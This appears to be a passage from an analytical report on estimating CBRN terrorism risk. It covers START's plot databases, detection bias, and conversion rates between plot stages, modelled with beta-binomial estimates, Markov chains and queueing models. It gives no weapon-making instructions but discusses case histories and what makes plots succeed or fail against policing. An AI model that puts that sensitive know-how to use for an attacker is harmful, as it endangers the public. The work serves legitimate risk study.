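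The fullest reply came from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. They use a common formula for the risk from terrorism:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given attack) × consequences

They agree that the probability of attack is the hardest term to estimate, and that it changes as terrorists adapt. They propose that analysts specify the current defences and the terrorists' current motives and capabilities, estimate the probability given those conditions, and estimate it again when the defences change. They see no fundamental difference from reactor analysis, where every probability also depends on the state of the plant.

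Ezell and colleagues add that intelligence officers already make such judgements in words, which are easy to misread. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the State Department had understood. He then asked his colleagues what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Using numbers would have prevented the misunderstanding, but it would also have shown how widely the experts disagreed about the same evidence.

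The logic of conditional probabilities is sound, but the conditions are much harder to observe than in a reactor. The NRC can find out whether a plant has installed a new pump, but Ezell and colleagues concede that it is "next to impossible" to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and adjusted their plans. They suggest presenting any revised estimate alongside the baseline.

Their reply also supports expert judgement more than it supports historical counts. An expert can at least try to estimate a probability under today's defences. A count covering 1990 to 2024 combines attempts from before and after the 2001 attacks, so the resulting rate averages over very different defences and groups. Using only recent attempts would make the conditions more uniform but leave fewer events to count.

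### Modelling the attacker's choice

The Council's committee proposed three ways to calculate terrorists' choices instead of asking experts how probable each choice is. In one, a *decision tree*, the terrorists choose the option with the highest expected damage, while technical success and other uncertain events are still assigned probabilities.

In an invented example, attack A has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and attack B has a 60% chance of killing 50. The expected tolls are 100 and 30, so the terrorists choose A. A new defence cuts A's chance of success to 2% and its expected toll to 20. The terrorists then switch to B, which has an expected toll of 30. An analyst who assumed they would stick with A would overestimate the benefit of the defence.

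Another proposal finds the defender's best investments, assuming that terrorists will see them and choose the most damaging attack that remains. It also includes what the defender can do after an attack to limit the damage. The committee's third proposal uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It draws the uncertain payoffs at random many times and records how often each choice is best.

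DHS objected that these models assume terrorists know which attack would do the most harm. Even the US government can't always predict that for a biological attack, so the models would need to use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which nobody knows. The National Academies chapter answers that if terrorists aren't trying to cause the most deaths, the defender will do better than the model predicts. This may justify the assumption for a cautious defence planner, but the assumption would make a forecast of deaths too high.

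In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua explore another approach, in which the defender models the opponent's decision under uncertainty about the opponent's aims and beliefs, and so obtains a probability for each choice. The analyst still needs expert judgement, but uses it earlier, to specify what those aims and beliefs might be.

Analysts still need counts of attempts or expert estimates to set an attempt rate, because a model of which attack terrorists would prefer does not by itself show how often anyone will try one.

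### When an abandoned plot continues with a bomb

The databases at the University of Maryland provide some direct evidence of switching. Binder reports that terrorists are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, and that at least 12 (37.5%) led to a conventional plot. Even if the 32 are representative, the 95% interval for this share is wide, from about 23% to 55%, because there are so few cases.

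The recorded plots may not be representative. Investigators may be more likely to learn of an abandoned chemical plot if they arrest the same people later for planning a bombing, which would make the recorded share of plotters who switched weapons too high. But Binder suggests that the perpetrators of some successful conventional attacks may have considered CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out, which would make the share too low. The totals also don't show why the plotters switched. They may have been responding to a defence, or they may have found a bomb easier.

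Plotters can also switch from a conventional attack back to a chemical one. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped its plan for a chemical attack and tried to place a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell's controller in Syria directed it back to a chemical attack, which the authorities stopped. An analyst who considered the chemical attempt over when the cell first dropped it would have missed the second chemical plot.

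When an adversary stops an attempt and later resumes it, the analyst can count one attempt that paused or two attempts, the first of which failed, provided that the analyst counts the same way for both the attempt rate and the conversion rates. Counting one attempt and ignoring its resumption makes the estimated attack rate too low if any resumed attempts succeed.

The Sydney case also shows that the CBRN attempt rate can depend on defences against other weapons. Better airport security might cause a few groups to consider chemical weapons, even if nothing about those weapons has changed.

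If a group permanently switches to a bomb, its attempt has ended for an estimate of CBRN attacks alone, but not for an estimate of all mass-casualty attacks or of how much a defence reduces them. Suppose ten chemical plots a year each have a 5% chance of causing mass casualties, for an expected 0.5 attacks. A new control makes all ten groups give up their chemical plans, but 37.5% of them turn to conventional plots, each with a 10% chance of causing mass casualties. The control prevents an expected 0.5 chemical attacks but adds 0.375 conventional ones, for a net reduction of 0.125. The expected total would rise if the conventional plots were more than about 2.7 times as likely to succeed as the chemical ones.

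The number of deaths could still fall, because a CBRN attack might kill far more people than a bomb. The calculation also assumes that groups forced to give up would behave like the groups in Binder's record, many of which may have given up for other reasons. Binder mentions that a government might conceivably decide not to push plotters away from CBRN weapons if their conventional plots would be more dangerous.

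### Uses that survive the objection

The method works best after a plot has ended. By then the group has chosen its weapon and perhaps its target, so an analyst can concentrate on whether the remaining technical steps would have worked. The group might still have changed its plans, but the analyst has fewer choices to predict than in a forecast. Conversion rates for technical stages can also apply to similar groups with similar resources.

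Counts of attempts remain useful for detecting change, including adaptation by adversaries. If chemical plots become rarer while the same kinds of group plan more bombings, a plausible explanation is that these groups are switching from chemical weapons to bombs. Analysts can see this pattern only if they track both kinds of plot.

Short-term forecasts can also remain usable, provided analysts state which defences and groups they assume will stay the same. Ranking different attacks is less demanding, because errors that affect every attack equally cancel out. But a ranking can change if a defence makes terrorists prefer a different weapon.

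Analysts can estimate the benefit of a new defence twice, first assuming that terrorists don't switch and then assuming that they choose their best alternative. In the example of the four acquisition routes, this gives a reduction of between 0% and 40%. Evidence such as Binder's can help narrow the range, although 32 abandoned plots won't narrow it much.

The objection is most damaging to long-term forecasts that treat a historical rate as fixed. It also means that a low rate doesn't justify removing the defences that were in place when analysts measured it, since those defences may be part of why few people tried.

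## Databases of plots and attempts, and what they miss

The most detailed public record of CBRN attempts comes from START, the terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START's researchers use only public sources, so they miss any attempt that nobody noticed or that a government kept secret. They probably miss a larger share of abandoned plans than of attacks, because attacks are harder to hide. Conversion rates calculated directly from the counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

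### How START built its record

START called the first version of its database POICN, short for Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced it to a field that had relied mostly on theory or a few famous cases. An event qualifies if it was deliberate, it involved actual, planned or threatened violence, and the people behind it acted independently of any state. Damage to property counts as violence. A group that accepts materials or training from a government still qualifies if the government doesn't direct the operation. START leaves out crimes with no ideological motive.

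*From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) lists four types of event: proto-plots, plots, attempted acquisitions, and actual or attempted use. A *proto-plot* is an event that might lay the groundwork for a plot, such as a group hiring a scientist with relevant skills, or somebody discovering a chemical weapons manual. A manual doesn't show that anyone even intends an attack, which is the first stage, so an analyst counting precursors should leave out most proto-plots.

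*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) uses three broader categories. "Plot/pursuit" covers everything from a discussion about getting an agent to a failed attempt to acquire one, "possession" means acquisition without use, and "attack" means any use. Production has no separate category, so a group that stole a canister of industrial chemicals counts the same as one that made its own agent.

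The total has changed with revisions as well as with new events. Breiger and colleagues reported 534 events for 1990–2015, but Binder and Ackerman reported 517 for 1990–2017, so START must have removed or merged at least 17 while adding two more years. The successor to POICN, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, has 593 events for 1990–2024, 76 more than Binder and Ackerman reported. Binder says that no year since 2017 has had more than ten, so 2018–2024 can account for at most 70 of the increase. At least six must be older events that START found late or had previously left out. Its researchers went back as far as 2000 looking for such cases, and the counts for the last few years will probably rise in the same way.

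START also rates how credible each event is. Its researchers first discard sources they judge incompetent or biased about the event. An event gets the lowest rating if only one source remains, or if all the remaining sources depend on the same original report. It gets the middle rating if it has two independent sources, and the highest if it has three, or two with opposing biases. According to Breiger and colleagues, just over half of the events had the highest rating in 2016.

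Even a well-documented event may provide little evidence about mass-casualty attacks. The database includes a 2008 attack near Kandahar in which two men on motorcycles sprayed acid at schoolgirls and blinded two of them. It counts as a chemical attack under START's rules, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the attackers could have killed hundreds of people.

### Which events were attacks

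Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Binder's percentages imply that about 52% of the events involving chemicals were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with about 21% of those involving biological agents. Only 28 attacks or attempted attacks used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from person to person. The last radiological attack or attempted attack was in 2009. About 3% of all events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material.

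The share also varies by ideology:

| Ideology or motive | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
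| All others | 25 | 14 | 56% |

Binder labels the last column "success", but the figures include attempted attacks, so an attacker whose device failed still counts as a success. The column is closer to the rate at which cases progressed from a first recorded sign of interest to attempted use.

Binder also misstates the share of attacks known to have killed someone, giving 65 of 284 as 31.3% when it is 22.9%. Even leaving out the 28 attacks for which the number of deaths is unknown would raise the share only to about 25%.

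### Criminals and older biological cases

While looking up perpetrators, START's researchers found so many purely criminal cases that they started a separate database for them. It is still a prototype, with 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 48 were attacks or attempted attacks. Individuals acting alone were responsible for 87% of all 71 events. All 29 biological events involved toxins, usually ricin.

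Leaving these cases out of the main database greatly lowers some counts. Four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 were purely criminal, so the main database omits them. START's data on perpetrators include 12 individuals who each killed at least five people, and all 12 had criminal motives. The criminal database averages roughly seven events a year over its main period, not far below the annual number of ideological events in recent years.

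Whether to include criminals depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Somebody who poisons a business rival shouldn't count toward the rate of attempted mass-casualty attacks. But criminals have to obtain and prepare an agent just as terrorists do, so their failures are useful evidence about the technical stages. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998) includes criminals for this reason, and because Carus could confirm so few terrorist cases.

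Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, tried to trace every public allegation of illicit biological activity in the twentieth century. His 2001 revision covers 269 cases. Twenty of them concern covert action by states, and he could confirm 180 of the other 249. Terrorist cases had the lowest confirmation rate, with 27 of 54 confirmed.

| Furthest confirmed activity | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain | Total |
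|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

In these counts, the conversion rate depends heavily on the starting point. People used an agent in 21 cases, which is 12% of the 180 confirmed cases but 64% of the 33 in which they had acquired one. The 12% figure is low mainly because three-quarters of the 180 cases are threats and hoaxes, many of them letters falsely claimed to contain anthrax. Of the five terrorist groups that used an agent, only one, the Rajneeshee cult, is known to have made anyone ill. It contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984.

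At first, only three of the 12 terrorist cases in Carus's data dated from the 1990s, but after further research, 19 of the 27 cases in the 2001 revision did. Carus saw this as a sign of growing interest in biological agents. He may be right, but recent cases are also easier to find, and journalists were paying much more attention to bioterrorism by the end of the decade.

### How attempts enter the record

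All 22 anti-abortion events in START's main database were attacks, compared with two of the 22 right-wing events. Taken literally, these figures would mean that anti-abortion extremists carried out every attack they planned, while right-wing extremists carried out about one in ten.

A more likely explanation is that the two sets of events came to light in different ways. START's database of perpetrators, which includes only identified people, lists 56 right-wing extremists but two anti-abortion ones. This suggests that police uncovered most of the right-wing plots by catching the plotters, whereas most of the anti-abortion attacks became known because victims reported them. Anti-abortion extremists who planned an attack and then lost interest would have left nothing for START to find. Some of the difference could be real, since the right-wing plotters may have wanted weapons that were harder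 to make.

The same distortion probably explains why 75% of the events with an unknown motive were attacks. A poisoning can make the news even when there is no suspect, but reporters rarely learn of a plot without also learning who planned it and why.

Countries differ in the same way. Attacks made up 42 of 52 events in Iraq and 23 of 24 in China, but at most nine of 31 in the United Kingdom. War makes attacks easier to carry out, so part of this gap must be real. But British police and courts publicise plots they stop, while a failed plot in wartime Iraq could easily go unreported. The United States has 21% of all events in the main database and 62% of those in the criminal one, and Binder similarly attributes much of this to its relatively open justice system.

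The US figures also changed as START continued its work. Ackerman and colleagues counted 88 US events up to 2013, of which 47 were attacks. Binder counted 125 events up to 2024, of which 49 were attacks, so the total rose by 42% and the number of attacks by only 4%. The share of events that were attacks fell from 53% to 39%. The police may have become better at stopping plots, or START may have become better at finding plots that never led to an attack, and we can't tell from the counts alone how much of the fall was real.

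The 2014 figures also include only six US cases of possession without an attack. With the 47 attacks, this implies that 89% of those who obtained an agent used it. The share is probably this high mainly because most people who obtain an agent and don't use it are never detected, although some of the attackers may have bought an ordinary chemical and used it the same day.

### Correcting for detection bias

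If an analyst can estimate how likely each outcome is to enter the record, the correction is simple. For each outcome *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of recorded attempts and *dᵢ* the probability that such an attempt gets recorded. The estimated true number is then *nᵢ* ÷ *dᵢ*, and:

true conversion rate = (*n* ÷ *d* for successes) ÷ (sum of *nᵢ* ÷ *dᵢ* over all outcomes)

In an invented example, START-style research finds 100 groups that acquired material. Forty produced a weapon, police arrested another 45, and 15 gave up. Suppose the record includes 80% of the groups that produced a weapon, 90% of those arrested (because arrests usually lead to a public trial), and only 10% of those that gave up.

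| Outcome after acquisition | Recorded | Chance of being recorded | Estimated true number | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a weapon | 40 | 0.8 | 50 | 20% |
| Police stopped the group | 45 | 0.9 | 50 | 20% |
| Group gave up | 15 | 0.1 | 150 | 60% |
| Total | 100 | | 250 | 100% |

The corrected conversion rate is 20%, compared with an apparent rate of 40%. The record also overstates how effective the police are. They stopped 20% of the groups, rather than the apparent 45%, because most of the groups that failed did so without police intervention.

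The method's weakness is that its result depends most on the share of abandoned plots that are recorded, which is also what analysts know least about. If only 5% of the groups that gave up entered the record, the true conversion rate would be 12.5%. START recorded 32 abandoned plots among the 309 events that were not attacks, and nobody knows how many other plots were abandoned.

Researchers can estimate the number of missing plots by comparing two separate searches. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose a search of news reports finds 60 failed plots and a search of court records finds 40, with 20 in both. The news search found half of the plots in the court records, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all failed plots, which puts the total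 at about 120. Together the searches found 80, so about 40 are missing.

Researchers can use the overlap between plots found in news reports and those found in court records to estimate how many plots both searches missed. But reporters learn about many plots from the courts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. A plotter who gave up without telling anyone also has no chance of appearing in either search. The comparison can therefore give a useful minimum for the number of failed plots, but not a reliable total.

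Missing failures don't change the attack rate if the analyst corrects both factors, as with the unnoticed efforts in the first section's example. Here the number of groups that produced a weapon rises by only a quarter, from 40 to 50, entirely because of the successes missing from the record.

### Hidden successes and doubtful cases

Missed successes are therefore the more serious problem for estimating the attack rate. If the record in the example included only 40% of the successful groups, there would be 100 successful groups instead of 50. The conversion rate would be 33%, and the expected number of attacks would double.

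A successful attack can stay hidden if it looks like a natural illness. Carus found that nearly all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan would fail if anyone realised the outbreak was deliberate. The first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared in 1997, 13 years after the attack made about 751 people ill. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to miss, so these omissions mainly affect counts of production and small-scale use.

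False or exaggerated cases distort the counts in the opposite direction. Undercover officers sometimes supply a suspect with what looks like a weapon. In a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge in Ohio, an undercover FBI employee sold the plotters fake explosives. If police run a similar operation against someone who wants a chemical weapon, a database may record the case as a plot that reached acquisition. The suspect might never have got that far alone, so including the case can make acquisition look easier than it is. It can also make later stages look harder, because the police never intended to let the plot continue.

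Criminal charges can also suggest more intent than the evidence supports. Carus describes Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups, who bought plague bacteria. Harris said he wanted to research treatments, and investigators found no evidence of a more sinister aim. Another American, Thomas Lavy, was arrested for possessing ricin and killed himself before anyone established why he had it. Both men acquired an agent, but it isn't clear that either should count towards the rate of attempted attacks.

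Claims of success can be just as doubtful. A Polish official said that the wartime resistance had killed 200 Germans with biological agents, but Carus found no confirmation.

An analyst can allow for such cases by multiplying each recorded count by the share of cases that are probably genuine before dividing by the detection probability. If a third of the 45 arrests in the example did not involve a real attempt, the corrected conversion rate would rise only from 20% to 21%, because the groups that gave up still make up most of the total. The analyst could instead use only START's most credible events, but this may make detection bias worse. Attacks attract more reporters than plots do, so requiring several independent sources probably removes more failures than successes.

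### Clusters and the falling count

China reported 24 events in 35 years, and Chinese authorities attributed 22 of them, all from 1998, to one group. Because those 22 events aren't independent, they provide much less information than 22 attempts by different groups would.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of independent events:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

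Here *n* is the total number of events, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For a single cluster of 22 events with *ρ* = 0.5, the effective number is about two.

Much of the rest of the database is clustered too. Binder links three surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State in 2014–2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. Standard errors calculated as if every event were independent will therefore be too small, and analysts should calculate uncertainty from the number of groups instead.

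Pooling such different groups can also hide opposite patterns. Breiger and colleagues analysed 175 high-credibility events from 1998 to 2011 to see which features distinguished groups that possessed an agent from those that only pursued one. Overall, events involving religious extremists were less likely to reach possession, but in one cluster, mostly from South Asia in 2007–2011, they were more likely to. The researchers suggest that weak policing there may have left religious extremists freer to use acid. An average conversion rate for religious extremists would be misleading both for that cluster and for the others.

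Clustering also complicates the trend. Events rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000, except in 2005 and 2014–2017. The average for the whole period is 16.9 events a year, about 70% more than the highest count in any year since 2017, so it probably overestimates today's attempt rate.

Some of the decline may disappear as START finds more old cases, but it would have to find very many to remove the decline altogether. A few campaigns produced most of the peaks in attacks, so their end explains part of the fall. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia.

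Plots that did not lead to an attack followed a different course. They increased until 2005, dropped sharply, and rose again in 2008–2012 and 2015–2020. Binder thinks these changes track the level of law enforcement. If so, the count partly measures how hard the police were looking. The last rise and fall also came one to two years after the corresponding changes in Islamic State's attacks. Comparing plots and attacks from the same year could therefore make the share of plots that lead to attacks look unusually high at the start of a campaign and unusually low after it ended.

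### Cases from 2025 and 2026

START last updated the main database on 31 December 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, so later cases have to come from courts and news reports. Those cases raise the same problems of detection and classification.

In January 2025, a teenager pleaded guilty to murdering three girls with a knife in Southport, England, and to producing ricin. Police had found the ricin when they searched his home after the attack. Without the attack, they might never have discovered it. Investigators didn't establish an ideological motive, so the case seems to fit START's criminal database better than its main one.

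In October 2026, a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges* (Salley, 2026) identified him as one of the men convicted in the 2012 plot. If a court convicts him, his case would count as an acquisition. To also count it as an attempted attack, an analyst would need evidence of what he meant to do with the ricin. His earlier conviction makes an ideological motive more plausible but doesn't establish one.

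A month later, prosecutors charged a man with sending fake poison letters to election officials (Butler 2026, *'A calculated attempt to terrorize'*). Carus would have counted the letters among his threats and hoaxes, but START's rules for criminal cases exclude them. Nobody needs to acquire a toxin to send a harmless powder, so counting such letters as attempts would make people who try to acquire a toxin seem much less likely to succeed than they really are.

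## Estimating the rate of passage from each stage to the next

The simplest estimate of a conversion rate is the number of actors who completed a stage divided by the number who completed the previous one. Estimating the uncertainty in that ratio is harder, and so is multiplying several ratios without mixing up the groups they describe.

### One stage

Suppose an analyst records *s* successes in *n* attempts and had no reason beforehand to favour any rate between 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model then gives a probability distribution for the rate:

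rate ~ Beta(*s* + 1, *n* − *s* + 1), with mean (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Gelman's estimate of 1 in 52 for a tied election is this mean with *s* = 0 and *n* = 50. The middle 95% of the distribution is an interval for the rate.

Righetti took four such ratios from START's database. The last column applies the formula to his counts.

| Events included | Successes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
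| All events | 263 of 581 | 45% | 41–49% |
| Individuals acting alone | 21 of 82 | 26% | 17–36% |
| Biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% | 14–28% |
| Individuals with biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% | 12–34% |

Righetti describes a success as obtaining a weapon, but his count of 26 successes out of 130 looks more like a count of attempts to use one. It is almost the same as Binder's count of 28 attacks or attempted attacks among about 132 biological events. If these are the same events, Righetti's ratio covers every stage from first interest to attempted use, and an analyst who multiplied it by a separate rate for use would count that stage twice.

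Righetti also calculates a ratio from Carus's twentieth-century cases, in which eight of 14 terrorists with a confirmed interest in biological agents acquired one (57%, with an interval from 32% to 79%). This is higher than the 20% estimate, probably in part because it only measures success up to acquisition. Righetti expects both sources to overstate success because of detection bias.

An analyst using this table can easily count the same disadvantage twice. To estimate the rate for an individual with a biological agent without the last row, they might start from the overall rate of 45%, reduce it because individuals succeed less often than average, and reduce it again because biological plots do too. This gives about 11%, about half the observed 21%. The two reductions overlap because 48 of the 82 events involving individuals were biological. Among biological events, individuals succeeded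 about as often as everyone else (21% and 20%). Among the rest, they succeeded in 11 of 34 events, or 32%, compared with 54% for everyone else.

The overall figure of 45% mostly describes chemical weapons. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts roughly 400 chemical incidents, about half of which led to actual use. The overall figure has a narrow interval because it includes so many events, but it would be a poor guide to any biological plot. All four intervals are also too narrow because the events are clustered.

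### A chain with several ways to end

Clark and Guarrieri (2021), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, used the 517 events then in POICN and linked the stages in a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of each move is fixed and depends only on the current state. Their simulated adversary forms a plot, chooses a type of weapon, acquires an agent, turns it into a weapon and tries to use it. At each stage the adversary can also stay put, abandon the plot or be interdicted. Abandonment, interdiction and attempted use are *absorbing* states, meaning the simulation ends when it reaches one of them.

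Clark and Guarrieri wanted separate results for different kinds of perpetrator, but some kinds had few events. So they kept all 517 events in every simulation and gave more weight to those that matched the perpetrator they were simulating. For a cult, 43 events matched and 474 did not. They gave each group a weight of 50, which appears to give each half the total influence. One cult event would then count as much as about 11 non-cult events.

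This makes the estimates more stable, but the equal split is arbitrary, and Clark and Guarrieri acknowledge that other researchers may choose different values. In Binder's later figures, 61% of cult events were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with 47% of all other events. An equal split would give 54%. If the 43 cult events came from 43 independent groups, an analyst should probably give them more than half the weight. But Aum Shinrikyo was responsible for many of the attacks, so these events provide much less evidence about cults in general than events from 43 independent groups would.

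In the model, the type of perpetrator, the weapon and the outcome were correlated. The model covers only adversaries who had already begun to pursue CBRN weapons, so it can be used to estimate conversion rates but not how often attempts begin. Clark and Guarrieri counted groups that failed to make a viable weapon as having abandoned their plots. This is reasonable for predicting how plots end, but it combines groups that couldn't continue with groups that chose not to, and a new defence might affect the two very differently.

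This invented example shows the calculation on a smaller chain. Each row gives the probability that a group will be in each state three months later.

| State now | Acquired material | Produced a weapon | Used it | Gave up | Interdicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired material | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Produced a weapon | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A group that has acquired material has a 40% chance of leaving that stage each quarter, including a 10% chance of moving on to production. The share of these groups that eventually reach production is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. A group in production has a 50% chance of leaving that stage each quarter, including a 20% chance of using a weapon, so the share that eventually use one is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Of all groups that acquire material, 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% eventually use a weapon, 55% give up, and the police stop the other 35%.

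For longer chains, or chains in which groups can move backwards, analysts use matrix algebra. They put the probabilities of moving among the unfinished states in a matrix *Q*, and the probabilities of moving from those states to the end states in a matrix *R*. The share of groups that reach each end is then:

*B* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*

The entries of (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, give the average number of quarters that a group spends in each state. In the example, a group spends an average of 2.5 quarters between acquisition and production.

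The chain can also be used to estimate how much interdiction reduces weapon use. If the police made no arrests and nothing else changed, the two conversion rates would be 0.1 ÷ 0.3 and 0.2 ÷ 0.3, and 22% of groups, rather than 10%, would use a weapon. But more groups might try if they had less fear of arrest.

Analysts have to choose carefully which states in a model are absorbing, meaning that a suspect who enters them never leaves. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Criminal Investigations* (2019) describes suspects who can move between preparing an attack, carrying it out and a harmless "neutral" state. If neutral is the only absorbing state, every suspect eventually ends up there, even those who attack on the way. Making attack a second absorbing state lets analysts calculate the probability that a suspect eventually attacks.

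Fixed transition probabilities can't describe an adversary who responds to defences. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) lets the probabilities vary with the type of attack, the attacker's intent and capability, and the police's defences. It models lone attackers with knives, crossbows, guns, vehicles or bombs. A similar model for CBRN plots would need separate probabilities for many combinations of these conditions, and with a few hundred recorded events, most combinations would have no data.

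### Plots that have not finished

Some groups in any record will still be trying to reach the next stage when the analyst counts them. Suppose 100 groups have acquired material, of which 20 have produced a weapon, 40 have failed and 40 are still trying. Counting the last 40 as failures gives a conversion rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 33%.

A better method counts the time each group has spent trying. If the 100 groups have spent 120 years in total, they produced weapons at a rate of 20 ÷ 120 = 0.17 per group-year and failed at a rate of 0.33 per group-year. If those rates stay constant, a third of all groups will eventually produce a weapon, but only 13% will do so within one year and 21% within two. When some groups are still in a stage, its conversion rate therefore needs to be given for a specific period.

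The same reasoning links the attempt rate to the number of plots under way:

average number under way = new plots per year × average duration in years

In *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots*, Kaplan used indictments to estimate the duration of 30 jihadi plots in the United States. For many of them he could find only an earliest and a latest possible starting date, and his data excluded plots that nobody had yet discovered. After correcting for both problems, he estimated an average duration of nine months, with 95% of plots lasting between one and 25 months. He concluded that about three plots had been active at any time since September 2001, which implies about four new plots a year.

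These figures depend on the event from which time is measured. Righetti cites a finding that lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for groups. If four people a year began preparing and each remained active for 1,900 days, about 21 would be active at any time, seven times Kaplan's figure.

Time also matters because the police must find a plot before its members complete it. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models undercover work against terrorists who start 100 plots a year and would need an average of one year to complete each. At any time, about half of the government's 30 agents are looking for plots, and the rest are busy with plots they have infiltrated. Each agent who is looking finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, so 15 agents find it at a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with a completion rate of 1 a year.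 The agents so stop 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60% of plots, and the average number of undetected plots falls from 100 without agents to 40 with them.

In Kaplan's model, the attempt rate can change the conversion rate. If terrorists started 200 plots a year instead of 100, about 22 of the 30 agents would be busy, leaving eight to look for new plots. Solving his equations for this case shows that the agents would stop only 44% of plots, and attacks would nearly triple, from 40 to about 112 a year. CBRN plots are too rare to have this effect on their own, but the same police also deal with bombings and shootings, so a wave of those could make a chemical plot more likely to succeed.

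These models assume that a group's chance of moving to the next stage doesn't depend on how long it has been trying or what it has done before. Freeman, Tucker and Merten (2010), in *Pathways to Terror*, found evidence against this. They dated the preparations for 23 attacks and plots, nearly all with conventional weapons. Training and general planning usually came more than a year before the attack, recruitment and financing six months to a year before, and buying weapons and other final preparations in the last few months. Eight of the cases were repeat attacks, which took less time because the group already had much of what it needed.

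The order also varied. For example, the group that bombed the warship USS Cole in 2000 received money before it decided to attack. Freeman and colleagues chose cases with good records and included only two plots that the authorities stopped in advance. Their lead times therefore mostly describe groups that got as far as attacking, and can't show how long an unsuccessful group keeps trying.

Righetti examined that question using case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of experts, and compared the results with studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He estimates that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who work on a biological weapon for a month, 32% would still be trying at three months, 16% at six months and 8% at a year. If people instead gave up at a constant rate that left 32% at three months, only about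 0.2% would remain at a year. The likely reason for the difference is that the least committed people leave early, and those who remain are less likely to quit.

### Why the stages are correlated

The same sorting happens with skill and money, and it can make an estimate based on multiplying average pass rates badly wrong. Suppose that 10% of actors are able and pass each of three stages with probability 0.8, while the other 90% pass each with probability 0.1. The average probability of passing each stage across the whole population is 0.17, and multiplying three of these gives 0.0049, or about 5 in 1,000 actors. In fact, about 52 in 1,000 would be expected to pass all three stages, because nearly all the actors who reach the later stages are able ones.

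| Point reached | Able actors | Others | Total | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| Passed first stage | 80 | 90 | 170 | 0.17 |
| Passed second stage | 64 | 9 | 73 | 0.43 |
| Passed third stage | 51.2 | 0.9 | 52.1 | 0.71 |

About 52 of the 1,000 actors pass all three stages, a rate of 0.052, which is more than ten times the first estimate. The first stage removes most of the less able actors, so those who reach the second stage are a much stronger group. Multiplying the pass rates among the actors who reach each stage (0.17 × 0.43 × 0.71) gives the correct overall rate.

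The three stages are equally hard for any given actor, even though the conversion rate rises from 0.17 to 0.71. An analyst who looks only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the third stage is easy. To avoid this error, the analyst needs information about the actors, such as their training or budget, and needs to estimate the rates separately for each type.

Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded in ten operations. Those successes suggest that the surgeon is skilled, so the eleventh operation is more likely to succeed than the average operation. Ignoring such evidence is one form of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which somebody divides an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a result that is far too small. Righetti adds that no correction is necessary if people passed the earlier stage by luck.

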